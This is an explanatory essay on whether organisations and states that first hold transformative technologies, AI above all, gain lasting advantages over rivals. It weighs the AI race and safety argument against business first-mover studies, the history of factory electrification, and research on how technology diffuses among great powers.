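# Asymmetric advantage from transformative technologies: whether organisations with new AI capabilities outcompete their rivals, and what that does to competition and safety

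## What is the argument that new technology gives its holders a disproportionate advantage?

A firm or state that gets a powerful new technology before its rivals may gain far more than the size of its head start would suggest. A slightly better product can win most of a market, and a lead of a year or two can bring lasting superiority in wealth or arms. Those who argue for this idea of asymmetric advantage usually add that rivals who expect so large a prize will hurry, and so take fewer precautions. Economists and strategists had long debated these claims separately, in connection with patent races and arms races. From about 2014, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) combined them into a single argument, because they expected AI to be unusually powerful and, if its builders were careless, unusually dangerous.

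Most of the technologies at issue are what economists call general-purpose technologies. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three features of such technologies, which Jovanovic and Rousseau later used to compare electricity with information technology. General-purpose technologies spread to most sectors of the economy, keep improving and so get cheaper for their users, and make further inventions easier in the fields that adopt them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI has all three features, and adds that the greatest effects of general-purpose technologies often come from these further inventions.

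The benefit of getting the technology early is eventually larger than the first uses suggest, but it comes late, after the holder has paid for reorganisation, skills, data and equipment. A firm that has not made these complementary investments may have little to show for being early.

### The argument in six steps

1. The technology greatly raises what its holder can do.
2. Access is unequal for a time: some have the technology, or a better version of it, while their rivals do not.
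3. The holder converts its lead into market share, output or power.
4. The lead reinforces itself faster than diffusion erodes it. (Diffusion is the spread of a technology to others, who may buy it, copy it, read about it, steal it or hire the people who know it.)
5. Rivals foresee this and speed up.
6. They buy the speed with safety: less testing, earlier release, less willingness to abandon a risky project.

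Each step can fail, with different consequences. If the holder cannot convert its lead (step 3), there is no prize to race for. If it can, but the lead shrinks faster than it grows (step 4), the prize is temporary. Rivals still have a reason to hurry, but the loser faces some bad years rather than permanent subordination.

Steps 5 and 6 depend on what rivals *believe* about the prize, whether or not those beliefs are true. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage. AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. There is a little evidence that this expectation matters. The American research organisation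 RAND ran exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that the participants who thought AGI conferred a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Real cabinets may behave differently from participants in a game.

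### Where the argument came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its extreme form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough for their holder to achieve "complete world domination", and asked whether the front-runner in AI would get one.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how fast the technology is improving. Suppose one AI project is six months ahead of its rivals. At the ordinary pace of research, that is a minor lead. But if AI systems begin to do the research that improves AI, and progress runs twenty times faster, the same six months contain ten years of ordinary progress, enough to separate two generations of weapons.

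Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted this reasoning only in part. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, he pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries after a thousandfold rise in productivity. He agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

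*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, says the defining feature of a technology race is that "there are large gains from relative ...". Those gains need not amount to world domination, so the definition covers a contest between two software companies as well as one between two nuclear powers. Actors who face such gains have strong reasons to trade away safety, transparency and accountability for a better chance of coming out ahead.

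Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), applied the argument to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They note that a first mover can patent its invention or keep it secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and acquire scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. If each firm values first place more than second, a firm that cuts safety work to move faster lowers its rivals' expected ranking, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too. If they do, all the firms end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

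This does not happen in every industry, even though drug companies, for example, also gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces make firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their own safety failures. They also acknowledge a weakness in step 3, which is that late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and act on better information about the market. Some scholars hold that these benefits often outweigh the benefits of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic scenario with at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and do not predict that AI will fit it.

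In this decade, the argument has been made most prominently about states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, claims that whoever has superintelligence will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, trace the same thinking in American politics, from a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI to President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so step 5 may currently describe the United States better than China. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) had already treated talk of a race as a risk in itself, alongside the risks of an actual race.

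*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report built on a growth model of two competing economies, introduces an economic counterpart to Bostrom's term. The report's title refers to a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A country in that position might never have to attack anyone. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* explores this route, in which the leader in AI reaches world dominance through growth alone, without breaking any international norm.

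### Leads, advantages and rank

Much confusion in this debate comes from conflating a lead with an advantage. A lead is being ahead of a rival in capability, whether measured in months or in test scores. An advantage is the profit, market share, output or power that the lead yields. A company with the best model in the world can still lose money on it.

A RAND post that accompanies Sytsma's report and shares its title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, argues that countries can converge in AI capability without converging in economic outcomes. Two countries might have equally good models while one of them runs a hundred times as many copies. The post responds to the many observers who concluded that convergence was inevitable after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

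Gains also differ in whether they depend on being ahead of others. A hospital that reads scans faster with AI can treat more patients, and it keeps that gain even if a hospital in another city buys the same software. Economists would call this an absolute gain. Other gains exist only because someone else is behind, and for these a small difference in quality can matter a great deal.

A small lead in quality can win a whole market. Suppose firms A and B sell translation software to 1,000 buyers, and both charge $50 for a subscription. A's program gets 92 documents in 100 right and B's gets 90. Each buyer would pay up to $102 for A's program and up to $100 for B's. If every buyer compares the two and picks the better one, A sells 1,000 subscriptions and B sells none, even though A's product is only about two per cent better. A would sell the same 1,000 if its program got 99 documents right,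 because at equal prices buyers choose the better program however small its lead.

But this result depends on every buyer comparing A with B, and on A having enough computers to serve them all. If only 400 buyers compare, and the other 600 choose out of habit and split evenly, A gets 700 customers and B gets 300. If A has only enough computers for 600 customers, the remaining 400 go to B, however good A's program is.

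The price matters even more. B, with no customers, can cut its price to the $10 it costs to serve one. To keep its buyers, A must then charge slightly less than $12. It still sells to all 1,000, but its profit falls from $40,000 to about $2,000, or $2 per buyer. A's market share is still disproportionate to its lead, but its profit has shrunk to what the extra quality is worth to buyers. Anyone who asserts step 3 therefore has to specify what the lead produces, such as market share or profit. A large share with thin profits may be worth little unless it brings a further benefit, such as customer data that improves the next version, and that benefit belongs to step 4.

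Real markets seem to lie between these cases. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises work by David Autor and colleagues (2020), which found sales in American industries concentrating in "superstar firms" that serve large markets with few workers. But it also cites an older finding by Chad Syverson that, within narrowly defined manufacturing industries, a firm near the top of the productivity ranking gets 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as a firm near the bottom. Weaker firms do go out of business more often, but at any given moment many are trading at about half the leaders' productivity, which they could not do if every buyer went to the best firm. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to AGI, assumes that the second mover's payoff is approximately zero. Anyone who accepts that assumption has already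 granted steps 3 and 4.

### Users, developers and states

Three kinds of actor appear in the argument, and the evidence about one kind is a poor guide to the others.

*Users* are organisations that apply AI in their own work, such as banks, law firms and hospitals. Their rivals can usually get the same tools. According to *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2026), an organisation could gain an advantage simply by having access to a large language model until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months virtually anyone had access, and the advantage depended on how well an organisation used the tool. Step 2 is therefore the doubtful one for users, at least where the models themselves are concerned.

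*Developers* build and sell the models. They spend heavily before the first sale and little on each one after it. Dafoe also describes a feedback loop in which better AI attracts customers, whose data improve the AI. The cost structure and the feedback loop both favour a few large firms. However, frontier capability spreads quickly through rented access and through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and this works against concentration. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that this spread will reduce profit margins, and concludes that most firms would be unwise to train their own general-purpose model.

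States want security as well as income, and security depends more than most things on how a state ranks against others. States also have ways to catch up with a leader, or slow it down, that law-abiding companies don't have. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that present cybersecurity cannot prevent a state from stealing a model, and that states facing subjugation would consider sabotage and even military attack.

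AI developers, their customers and their countries may not all gain an advantage over their rivals. Suppose two American developers, well ahead of everyone abroad, fight a price war. Neither earns much, so their lead brings them little advantage. Their customers benefit a great deal, but none gains on its competitors, which have bought the same model. The United States may still be ahead of China. Whether a study finds that AI gives an advantage may therefore depend on which of these groups it examines.

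### The opposing view: diffusion erodes leads

The main reply to the argument is that even when a new technology is transformative, its first holder's lead doesn't last long, because rivals invest, imitate and shift their resources. The RAND post cites Britain's monopoly of machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors, both of which eroded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions the balance between great powers shifted towards the country that built the institutions to spread a technology through its whole economy, whether or not it had pioneered that technology. If he is right, a state may gain more from spreading a technology widely than from racing to develop it first.

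Some evidence from AI also suggests that a technological lead may not last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policymakers for assuming that a lead in AI will endure, and reports that the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The figures are persuasive evidence that leads can shrink, but they do not show who had the advantage, and they come from a period when AI systems did little of the research on their successors.

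People who believe in a lasting lead base their case on this last point. They expect AI to speed up its own improvement, and perhaps its own adoption, and they doubt that diffusion would speed up to match. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that if a country made progress at a hundred times the normal speed, leaks and spying would still move at the ordinary human pace, so its rivals would fall further behind however much they learned. This argument is stronger for slow channels, such as publication and the movement of staff, than for theft, because a spy who copies a finished model gets everything its developer has learned up to that day. But at a hundred times the normal speed, the copy would be about two years of normal progress behind within a week, and the spy would have to keep copying newer models.

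## Why do some firms that pioneer a technology keep their lead and others lose it?

Until the 1980s, business schools and consultants mostly taught that the first firm into a market would keep it. In 1986 Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, both at Stanford, found that they could not agree on what "first-mover advantage" meant. Their review of the research, *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), lists three ways being early can help a firm and four ways it can hurt. In most of this research, the pioneer is the first firm to sell a new kind of product. That firm may not have invented the product, and may be no better at making it than the firms that follow.

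### What protects an early lead

A firm that starts early can stay ahead in the technology because it has had more practice. In many industries, the cost of making one more unit falls by a roughly constant percentage every time cumulative output doubles. If that percentage is 20%, a pioneer that has made 8,000 units is three doublings ahead of a follower that has made 1,000, so its cost per unit is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the follower's. The pioneer can then make a profit at a price that would lose the follower money.

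Samsung did something similar in memory chips. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) describes how the company, once it led the market, released each new generation of chips before its rivals. It charged high prices while it had little competition and spent the profits on reaching the next generation first.

This kind of advantage lasts only as long as the knowledge stays inside the firm. Lieberman (1989) found that late entrants got into 39 chemical industries despite steep learning curves, because knowledge of the processes had spread. Patents can prevent this, but they can be expensive. Bell came to dominate the telephone market only after it settled a patent dispute with the telegraph company Western Union, and the settlement required Bell to pay 20% of its revenues for 17 years (Golder and Tellis, 1993, *Pioneer Advantage*). In most industries, patents seem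 to matter less than practice and a head start.

An early entrant can also take something that rivals need and cannot easily replace, such as a mineral deposit or a good site. Walmart opened discount stores in small towns, many of which had enough shoppers for only one. A second store would probably have lost money, so competitors had good reason to stay away. A place in customers' minds can be scarce too. Researchers found that the pioneering discount grocers in Trondheim, Norway, kept an advantage even though the chains' shops were much alike.

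The third mechanism in the 1988 article is switching costs, which buyers bear when they change supplier. A company that has trained its staff on one firm's product, or bought software that runs only on it, loses that investment if it switches. Sellers sometimes create such costs on purpose. American Airlines started its frequent-flyer programme in 1981, and a passenger who had collected miles gave something up by flying with another airline. But United launched its own programme within days, before many travellers had built up miles with American. Switching costs protect whichever firm the customer chose first, so they help a pioneer only if it signs up customers before its rivals arrive.

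Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which arise when a product, such as the telephone, becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The evidence on whether network effects protect pioneers is mixed. A 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables, which Lieberman and Montgomery summarise, found that strong network effects shortened the pioneer's survival on average, but lengthened it when the pioneer was large, or when the product was radically new or technologically advanced.

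The history of colour television suggests that a pioneer can lose its lead when its technology is incompatible with what people already use. CBS had an early colour system, but its sets could not receive existing black-and-white broadcasts, and black-and-white sets could not receive its colour broadcasts. Colour television spread only after RCA introduced a compatible system. Television had a strong network effect at the time, but it favoured black-and-white sets and so worked against CBS.

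High fixed costs can also protect a pioneer, because a second firm may not sell enough to recover them. Suppose a product costs $100 million to develop and $10 a unit to make, and customers will buy 10 million units at $25 each in the year before something replaces it. A firm that has the market to itself makes a profit of $50 million. If a second firm spends its own $100 million and takes half the sales at the same price, it earns $75 million after production costs and loses $25 million overall. It would probably do even worse, because the pioneer has already spent its development money and gains from staying in the market at any price above $10.

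The protection goes to the first firm to invest on a large scale, which is often not the pioneer. The business historian Alfred Chandler found that firms that committed to large-scale production tended to win industrial markets, whether or not they had entered first.

### What works against the pioneer

Imitation is usually cheaper than invention. In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they had duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. In the example above, a follower that could develop the product for $65 million would make $10 million from half the market if the price held at $25, so the fixed cost would no longer keep rivals out.

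Imitators have also become faster. A study of 46 major product innovations found that around 1900 a pioneer had the market to itself for almost 33 years on average. For innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986, the average was 3.4 years.

Later entrants also know more. A pioneer has to guess what customers want and which design will work, and it pays for its wrong guesses. Maxwell House launched the first freeze-dried coffee, Maxim, but Nestlé then found a better market position for its Taster's Choice and overtook Maxim (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998, *Late Mover Advantage*). Sometimes a pioneer's product works but the technologies it depends on are not ready. Firms that moved first to a new generation of machines for printing circuits onto silicon failed when other suppliers had not yet solved the problems with the masks and chemicals the machines needed.

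A shift in technology can make a pioneer's experience worthless. Digital Equipment Corporation was a highly successful pioneer of the minicomputer, a machine smaller and cheaper than a mainframe, but it collapsed when personal computers arrived. Being good at the old technology may even make a firm slower to adopt the new one, because its factories suit the old product and its organisation has settled habits. Lieberman and Montgomery call this incumbent inertia.

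There can be a rational side to this inertia. Suppose the pioneer makes $50 million a year from its existing product, and a better one would make $60 million but destroy the old one's sales. For the pioneer the new product is worth an extra $10 million a year. For a newcomer it is worth the full $60 million, so the newcomer will spend far more to develop it. The pioneer's reasoning holds only while no newcomer is in sight, though. Once one is, the pioneer is going to lose the $50 million anyway, and should replace its own product first. Gillette kept its lead in safety razors by doing this repeatedly, at the expense of its older brands. (It was not the pioneer. A company called Star had been selling safety razors since 1876, and Gillette entered in 1903.)

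### How often pioneers stay ahead

Anyone can find pioneers that kept their lead and pioneers that lost it, so the useful evidence comes from studies of many markets. Most early studies relied on PIMS, a database of managers' answers to questions about their own businesses. Among consumer goods businesses in PIMS, pioneers had an average market share of 29%, compared with 12% for late entrants.

Golder and Tellis saw two problems with such figures. The averages covered only the pioneers that survived, because firms that had gone out of business could not be surveyed. Also, 52% of the businesses in PIMS described themselves as "one of the pioneers", including several competitors in the same market. A manager at a dominant company may believe that it was first when the real pioneer disappeared decades ago.

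To get round this, Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories using 450 articles and 125 books written at the time. They could identify the first seller in 36 of the categories. They chose many of the categories in a way that favoured pioneers. Twelve came from a list of brands that led their markets in 1923, most of which still led 60 years later, and another seven had famous pioneers, such as Xerox and Polaroid. They also traced the early leaders, meaning the firms with the largest share when each market began to grow quickly.

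| In 36 product categories | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Mean market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |
| Average date of entry | first | 13 years after the pioneer |

The firms that led at the time of the study had entered even later, on average 20 years after the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, the gap was 11 years. Half of the post-war pioneers lost the lead within about five years, and the market was often still small while they held it.

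Leaving out failed pioneers nearly doubles the apparent reward for being first. Of the 36 pioneers, 17 had failed and so had no market share, while the 19 survivors had an average share of 19%. The average across all 36 was therefore 10%. Earlier studies found about 30%, and leaving out the failures accounts for about half of the difference. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to earlier researchers misidentifying the pioneers.

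Their comparison with early leaders is less persuasive. They define an early leader as a firm that has already won the largest share of a growing market, so it is unsurprising that few of them failed. A firm deciding whether to wait can choose to be a follower but not an early leader, and the study does not report how the average follower did.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant into copying machines, nine years after 3M's Thermofax. Lieberman and Montgomery reply in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (1998) that Thermofax needed coated paper, and that Xerox could just as well count as the pioneer of plain-paper copying. That would turn one of the great follower successes into a pioneer's success. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this objection, arguing that if researchers may divide markets as finely as they like, every leader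 will turn out to have pioneered something, and no evidence could count against the pioneer's advantage. Both points seem right, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact percentages. Tellis and Golder later extended the work to 66 markets and reached the same conclusion. In their account for MarketingProfs, they complain that the belief in being first leads companies to rush flawed products to market.

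A study's method can greatly affect whether it finds a first-mover advantage. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997) examined 90 tests from 22 studies. They estimated that a study had a 99% chance of finding an advantage if it measured success by market share, picked industries likely to favour pioneers, ignored differences in firms' abilities and left out firms that had died, but only an 8% chance if it did none of these. Lieberman and Montgomery were surprised that leaving out dead firms had no significant effect of its own. This need not contradict Golder and Tellis, because VanderWerf and Mahon counted how often studies find an advantage, whereas the 19% and 10% figures concern its size.

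Market share may also be the wrong thing to measure, as Golder and Tellis admit. A pioneer that disappeared after ten years may have been a good investment, and some pioneers hope from the start that a larger company will buy them. The evidence on profit is thinner. Boulding and Christen (2003) found that pioneers in the PIMS data were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that, because their costs were higher. Those businesses were all survivors, so the early profits probably look better than they would for pioneers as a whole. Still, a firm that expects 12 years of higher profits from being first has a reason to hurry, even if it knows the advantage will not last.

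By 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery had concluded that the order in which firms enter a market has an effect, mostly on market share, but that its size varies greatly between products and countries. The effect fades with time, though more slowly if the pioneer has longer before the first competitor arrives. It is also weaker than the effect of price and advertising, so a follower with enough money can often make up for being late. Lieberman now sounds more pessimistic, telling UCLA Anderson Review in *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well" and that the problem of the dead pioneers remains unsolved.

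### Why factories gained little from their first electric motors

These studies are about firms that sell a new product. A firm that buys a new technology for its own use has a different problem, because it has to make complementary investments before it benefits. The economic historian Paul David made this case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. His example was the electrification of American factories.

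A typical nineteenth-century factory got its power from one large steam engine or water wheel. This turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The system determined the factory's layout. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, so factories arranged them more by their need for power than by the order of the work. Buildings had several floors to keep the shafts short, and heavy frames to support the shafts' weight. If a shaft or the engine broke down, every machine it drove stopped. The shafts and belts also kept turning when only one machine was needed.

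When electricity became available, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. Others used several motors, each turning a shorter shaft for a group of machines. These owners saved some power but kept the belts, shafts and most of the old layout.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners then no longer needed the shafts or a building designed around them, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. They could also repair or extend one part of the plant while the rest kept running.

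The productivity gains from electrification took about forty years to appear. The first central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied about half by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade. David calculated that the growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth.

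Owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. Replacing a working steam-powered mill often saved less than the mill was worth, electricity was expensive at first, and few engineers or architects knew how to design a factory around small motors. The new system therefore spread first in fast-growing industries that had to build new plants anyway.

The electrification of factories offers evidence both for and against a lasting advantage for pioneers. A firm that attached an electric motor to its old shafts in 1895 was decades ahead of many rivals but gained little, and a competitor that built a new factory in 1920 could overtake it. However, rivals could easily buy a motor but needed years to copy a reorganised factory, so the advantage, though it came late, may have lasted longer. David's statistics describe whole industries, so they do not show whether the firms that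 reorganised first drove their competitors out of business.

### Computers and the gap between the best firms and the rest

*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016) is a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that uses company accounts from the computer age, covering more than twenty rich countries. It compares the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and year with all the others. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker grew by about 2.8% a year at the top manufacturing firms and about 0.6% at the rest. In services, the figures were about 3.6% and 0.4%. At the manufacturing rates, the ratio of the top firms' output per worker to that of the rest grows by about 30% in twelve years.

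However, the top 5% are not the same firms every year. If a more productive company replaces one in the group, the gap widens even though the replaced company has lost its lead. The OECD figures therefore show that being among the best has become more valuable, but do not by themselves show that leaders have become harder to displace.

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by David Autor and colleagues, looks at sales instead of productivity, using American census data from 1982 to 2012. Over that period, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38% to 43% in the average manufacturing industry and roughly doubled, to about 30%, in retailing. The paper also finds that workers' share of income fell mainly because sales shifted towards firms that already paid out a small share in wages, and that it fell little within the typical firm.

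Economists disagree about the cause. Autor and colleagues favour technology and tougher competition as the explanation. If customers can compare sellers more easily, and software lets a good firm serve more of them at little extra cost, sales move to the best firms. As evidence, they find that concentration rose more in industries with faster technical progress. The example of the two translation programs is similar, because the slightly better program took most of the market.

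The OECD paper puts more weight on slower diffusion. It suggests that weaker firms may have stopped catching up, perhaps because the knowledge they need is harder to copy than a machine. It notes that overall productivity growth was weaker in the industries where the gap widened most, which would be odd if the gap had widened only because the best firms were racing ahead.

Others blame weak competition. Gutiérrez and Philippon argue in *Declining Competition and Investment in the U.S.* (2017) that American markets have become less competitive and that leading firms invest less as a result. A firm with little competition can raise its prices, which makes it look more productive than it is because statisticians usually measure output by its value in money. Andrews and colleagues tried to correct for differences in pricing and still found a widening gap, though nobody can observe these differences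 directly. They also found that the gap grew more where governments had done less to open markets to competition, which fits this explanation as well as their own.

If the leaders are pulling away because they are better, they should be selling more at lower prices, whereas if they are shielded from competition, they should be producing less and charging more. Both patterns probably exist, in different industries. In the first case the advantage comes from the technology, but a shielded firm could keep its advantage long after losing its technical lead.

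### When being early paid

The most useful predictor in this literature may be how fast the technology changes. Suarez and Lanzolla (2005), whose scheme Lieberman and Montgomery adopt, compare the speed of technical change with the speed of market growth. If both are slow, as with Scotch tape, a pioneer can hold its position for a long time. If the market grows quickly but the technology changes little, an early firm can also do well, provided it can expand its factories and distribution fast enough. Their example is the sewing machine. Singer came to lead that market after entering in 1851, two years after the first four sellers, so even there a firm could succeed by being early without being first.

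If the technology changes quickly and the market grows slowly, as with digital cameras in their early years, the pioneer has little chance of early or lasting gains, because someone will bring out a better product before many customers have bought the first one. If the technology and the market both move quickly, as with personal computers, an early firm may make money for a while but will struggle to stay ahead. Similarly, a later study of European mobile operators found that the pioneers of second-generation networks gained market share and profit, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

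Even when a technology moves slowly, Lieberman and Montgomery think a pioneer needs at least one barrier to imitation to keep its lead, such as secrecy, a scarce asset, switching costs or a network effect. A pioneer also needs money. In a study of 4,480 firms in China, larger pioneers and those that committed more resources did better on both market share and profit.

General-purpose technologies do badly on the first test because one of their defining features is that they keep improving. Samsung stayed ahead in such conditions, but it had to win again with every generation of chips, using the profits from one generation to pay for the next. AI models change at least as fast, so a lasting lead for their developers would also depend on whether their current model helps them build the next one.

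## Have states that led in a new technology gained lasting power over others?

Researchers can compare pioneering firms with their followers in dozens of markets, but only a few states have ever been great powers. The evidence about states therefore comes from a handful of long episodes, and scholars disagree about most of them. In some episodes a new technology made one state richer than its rivals, and in others it gave one state weapons that the rest could not match. Wealth pays for weapons in the long run, but a technology can bring either advantage without the other.

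### Leading industries or widespread use

In the usual account, a country becomes powerful by pioneering the new industries of its age and selling their products to the world at a high profit. It stays ahead until the industries mature and others catch up. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, wrote that dominant powers historically achieved their position through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that in the 1980s many American policymakers feared Japan would become the leading economic power because its companies dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors.

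In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects this account. He argues that spreading a general-purpose technology faster than rivals do matters more than inventing it.

Suppose one country dominates a new industry that makes up 3% of its economy, and the industry's output doubles in ten years. That adds 3% to the country's income. A second country has no such industry, but a general-purpose technology raises output by 10% in sectors that make up 60% of its economy, which adds 6%. This comparison leaves out monopoly profits and any benefits the new industry brings to other sectors, which proponents of the leading-sector view think matter a great deal.

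The technology takes decades to spread. Ding thinks how fast it spreads depends mainly on how many people can work with it, and he calls the education and training that produce them "skill infrastructure". A country with the best scientists may therefore lose to one with many more ordinary engineers.

### Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan

Ding compares the two accounts across three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of the results by five scholars and Ding's reply.

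Britain led the first industrial revolution, and Ding puts more weight on the spread of machinery across many trades than on cotton, its most famous new industry. Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, whose associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes held lectures at night. Ding doesn't claim that this explains all of Britain's rise. He told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking only how new technology helped Britain if it did play the driving role.

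The late nineteenth century is a better test, because the two accounts predict different winners. The United States overtook Britain, although Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the day, and had a celebrated system of scientific education. American manufacturers had widely adopted interchangeable parts and machine tools, which cut metal to precise shapes, and used these methods to make guns, sewing machines and bicycles. The United States also applied basic chemical processes across many industries, though German scientists had made many of the discoveries.

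Japan's dominance of leading industries in the 1980s was not enough for it to overtake the United States. Computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. In Japan, computers did not change service industries deeply enough to have the same effect.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, has the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people. He puts its population in the 1990s at about a third of America's, so Japan would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. But he takes the American population to be 350 million, when it was nearer 260 million, about twice Japan's. Japan would still have needed about double the American income per head.

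Ding replies that Japan was a serious challenger, because its income per head peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. But these figures can't both use the same measure, because a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head has an economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably reflects the yen's very high exchange rate in the mid-1990s. Kang's objection therefore seems right about total size, and Japan was unlikely to overtake the United States however well it used computers. Ding's theory may still help to explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up.

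Drezner's main complaint is that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. Ding answers that researchers can make a reasonable guess from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen have a similar worry about institutions, that the theory can hardly fail if Ding identifies good training systems by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he does not specify what an effective system looks like, and that its form has changed from night lectures to computer science degrees. The book's statistical chapter, which compares training in software engineering with the spread of computers in a larger group of countries, helps a little, since most of those countries were never candidates for great-power status.

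Wei and Solingen also ask whether wars or a state's ambitions may drive the spread of technology, rather than the other way round. Three cases are too few to settle that. Drezner adds that Ding says little about politics, and that few governments will make sacrifices for a benefit that may be decades away. Ding thinks they could at least avoid doing harm. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, but that its policymakers are preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking.

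Ding's cases are evidence against the idea that the first country to hold a technology wins, but they do not show that advantages are short-lived. The United States overtook Britain more than a century ago, and Britain has never caught up.

### The advantage of backwardness

Starting late can even help a country. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the early 1950s that a backward country can borrow methods that the leaders spent decades developing, and can build the newest and largest plants without having to scrap old ones. The further behind it is, the more it can borrow, so its industry may grow in a sudden spurt.

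Gerschenkron thought a country that industrialised late could stay behind indefinitely if it found no substitute for what it lacked. Early British industrialists could often finance their factories from their own profits and local lenders. German industry needed more capital at once, and large banks supplied it. In Russia, which was poorer still, the state raised the money through taxes.

Followers also run out of knowledge to borrow from the leader. They then have to make their own discoveries, and their growth usually slows. Gerschenkron's theory is therefore better at explaining why leads shrink than why one country overtakes another.

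### Who can adopt a new way of fighting

An army can also borrow technology, but owning a weapon is different from being able to fight with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built his adoption-capacity theory on this difference in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He defines a military innovation as a new way of fighting, whether or not it involves a new device. In his theory, how far and how quickly an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it.

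The cost of adopting a new military technology depends partly on whether civilian industry wants it too. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives railways as an example. They let armies move much faster, but merchants also wanted them, so dense networks soon covered many countries and no state could keep a lasting advantage. Stealth technology, by contrast, has only military uses and is expensive and complex, so few countries can copy it. Adopting an innovation requires the most organisational change when it alters what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of the officers who run it.

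Innovations that are expensive but require little organisational change favour states that are already rich. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this group. Cheap innovations that disrupt the organisations adopting them favour newcomers. His example is suicide bombing, which al-Qaeda adopted and older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few can follow, and the leader can expect a longer advantage.

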